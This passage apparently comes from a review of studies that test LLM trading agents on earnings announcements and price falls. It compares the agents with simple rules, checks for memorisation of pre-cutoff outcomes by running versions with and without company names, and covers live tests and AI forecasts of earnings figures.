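The first test covers 598 earnings announcements. For Calder, which reports on Tuesday evening, the agent would decide at Monday's close, trade at Tuesday's open and close the position at Wednesday's close. It sees only headlines, past prices, similar companies' results, short selling and share sales by company insiders, all published before Monday's close. Another version reasons through this information in stages. Every agent decides twice, once with the company's name and dates and once without them.

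The controls were a few simple rules, such as buying before every announcement, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here predicts a rise or fall from the numerical inputs alone. The table shows the average return per announcement, relative to the S&P 500 and after costs. If an agent didn't trade, its return counts as zero.

| Decision-maker | Return with names | Return without names | Direction right, with names | Direction right, without names |
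|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +22.1 bp | – | 53.8% | – |
| Always buy | +18.1 bp | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +16.2 bp | −1.2 bp | 54.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | +13.7 bp | +10.9 bp | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +9.7 bp | +8.8 bp | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +5.7 bp | +1.6 bp | 53.8% | 51.5% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran only on 49 recent announcements and lost money. No agent beat the simple rules after correction for the number of comparisons. Most agents made nearly the same bet, since Llama bought before almost every announcement and over 80% of the other agents' trades were purchases. Adding reasoning steps or inputs made little difference.

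The always-buy rule earned 71.2 bp per announcement in 2020 and 4.1 bp in 2022, then lost 32.6 bp in 2026. Someone who tested a mostly buying agent only on 2020 announcements could have concluded that it anticipated earnings.

For the four models that ran on every announcement, the difference in alpha between the multi-step agent and the always-buy rule was between −12.6 and +2.9 bp, but for most of them the 95% ranges extend to almost 40 bp in either direction. The study found no advantage for the agent, but it can't rule out one of 20 bp per announcement.

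The clearest gains came on events before the training cutoff, when the models saw company names. On those events, Gemini's multi-step agent earned 32.6 bp per announcement with names and 1.4 bp without them. After the cutoff, the version with names lost 25.5 bp. This drop alone doesn't prove that the earlier profit came from memory, because Gemini's stated cutoff is January 2025 and the later events all come from 2026, when buying before earnings lost money anyway. Comparing the versions with and without names gives better evidence, because both traded the same announcements. Before the cutoff, names added 30.3 bp of alpha, about four times the standard error.

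GPT-5.6 Luna also received only the ticker symbol and the dates, with no news or prices. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its cutoff, which is far above chance, and 53.3% of the 137 after it. With so few later announcements, the drop is about 1.2 times its standard error and could be luck. Even so, the model did better on the early announcements without news or prices than any agent did across the sample with headlines and prices. Trading agents that used Luna hardly profited from this memory, which fits Jia's finding that models don't always use what they can recall.

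In the second test, the agents considered 409 cases in which a share fell at least 3% on a day with fresh bad news. They decided at that day's close whether to buy at the next open and hold for 20 trading days. Buying every time beat the average of the 56 shares by 0.94%, mostly because of 2020, and no agent did reliably better by choosing which falls to buy. Gemini's multi-step agent judged 368 of 385 falls larger than the news justified and bought in 96% of cases.

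Company names also helped the agents warn of further falls during the 2020 crash. Given a share that went on to fall another 10% and one that didn't, Gemini gave the first a higher probability of falling 73% of the time with names and 57% without. But names improved the multi-step agents' choice of shares to buy by no more before the training cutoff than after it, so that part of the benefit may come from general knowledge of the companies.

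Jackson Wang then looked only at events from July 2026 onwards, more than four months after the latest stated cutoff. The always-buy rule lost 61.2 bp per announcement over 75 announcements. One of 34 versions of the agents earned a return with a t-statistic of at least 2, over 17 trades. If 34 strategies had no skill and were independent, at least one would reach that t-statistic more than half the time. With so few announcements, a model would have to guess the direction correctly about 63% of the time for the result to be statistically significant, so this test could only have detected very large skill.

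The study provides little evidence on whether a model can score an announcement's text. In the earnings test, the text did not exist at the time, and in the other test, the agents read headlines only after the price had fallen. All the companies are large and still listed today, whereas most of the drift described in earlier sections was among small companies. Each model ran once, and the commercial models were mid-sized rather than the strongest available.

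### Explaining earnings reactions as they happen

A live test avoids the training cutoff problem because the outcome doesn't exist when the model answers. The US has more than 2,000 earnings announcements a quarter, so a live test on them can collect a useful sample quickly. Koijen and Levy (2026) ran one in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*. It covered 1,849 announcements from the fourth quarter of 2025, according to LeCompte's *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*.

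One study gave three leading models the transcript of each company's earnings call and asked how the market would react. It then measured how much of the variation in returns around the announcement the models' answers explained.

| Information used | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark based on the earnings surprise | 8% |
| Earnings surprise and a model's reading of the transcript | 11–16% |
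| The same, with a summary about 1/28 as long | 11–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with a rulebook learned from past errors | 17–19% |

A program built the rulebook by comparing the model's earlier predictions with what happened and adding a rule whenever it found a pattern in the errors. A simpler method that only rewrote the instructions cut the squared error by about 30%, mainly by correcting a general bias in the predictions. It did little to raise the share of variation explained.

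The learned instructions are readable. The simpler method's instructions told the model to treat good results as already priced in, so record profits and 20% growth usually counted as neutral. Another rule capped a telecom company's score if more of its customers were leaving. Rules like these address a weakness of ordinary tone scores, which are positive for nearly every company's release.

These numbers cover one quarter and measure agreement with the initial reaction, not forecasts of later returns. Siano's much smaller model, fitted to past returns and combined with financial surprises, explained 17.8% of the reaction to releases from 2021–2023. The samples and return windows differ, but the comparison gives no sign that larger models can explain much more of the reaction from text.

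Koijen and Levy also raise an objection to every historical backtest, including those with point-in-time models. A model trained only on text up to 2015 still relies on a design published in 2017 and on computers that did not exist until the 2020s. No trader could have used it in 2015, so the profits in such a test may have been available only because nobody had the tool.

The test has since opened to anyone through a competition supported by the trading firm Optiver, in which entrants' systems make predictions from earnings announcements as companies publish them. By July 2026 more than 40 systems were taking part. Because the predictions are recorded before the outcomes, the systems can't have memorised those outcomes in training. If the organisers publish every entry, readers can also see how many entries the best result was chosen from.

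### Forecasting the earnings figure

Forecasting earnings is a different task from forecasting share prices. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026, *Fortune*) reports a test of the AI company Samaya on 50 large companies that reported between 26 October and 5 November 2026. Samaya forecast each company's revenue or earnings per share at least a day before its report. Its forecasts were closer than the analysts' consensus for 40 of the 50 companies. For Verizon, Samaya forecast revenue of $34.52 billion, the consensus was $34.77 billion, and the company reported $34.31 billion.

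If a forecast is closer to the actual figure than the consensus is, it must be on the same side of the consensus as the actual figure. Samaya therefore correctly predicted, for at least 40 companies, whether they would beat or miss expectations. That is far better than chance, but it covers only one earnings season.

Shares of a company that beats the consensus earnings forecast often fall. In Wu and colleagues' data, the earnings surprise explained 3.3% of the variation in announcement-day returns, a correlation of about 0.18. If surprises and returns followed a joint normal distribution, a forecaster who always knew whether a company would beat the consensus would predict the direction of its shares correctly about 56% of the time. A forecaster who was right about the surprise 80% of the time would predict the direction correctly about 53% of the time. Since earnings can move a share by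 several percent, even that small edge could be worth money to someone who traded before the announcement. The *Fortune* test compared forecasts with reported figures, not share returns, so it can't show whether the edge exists.
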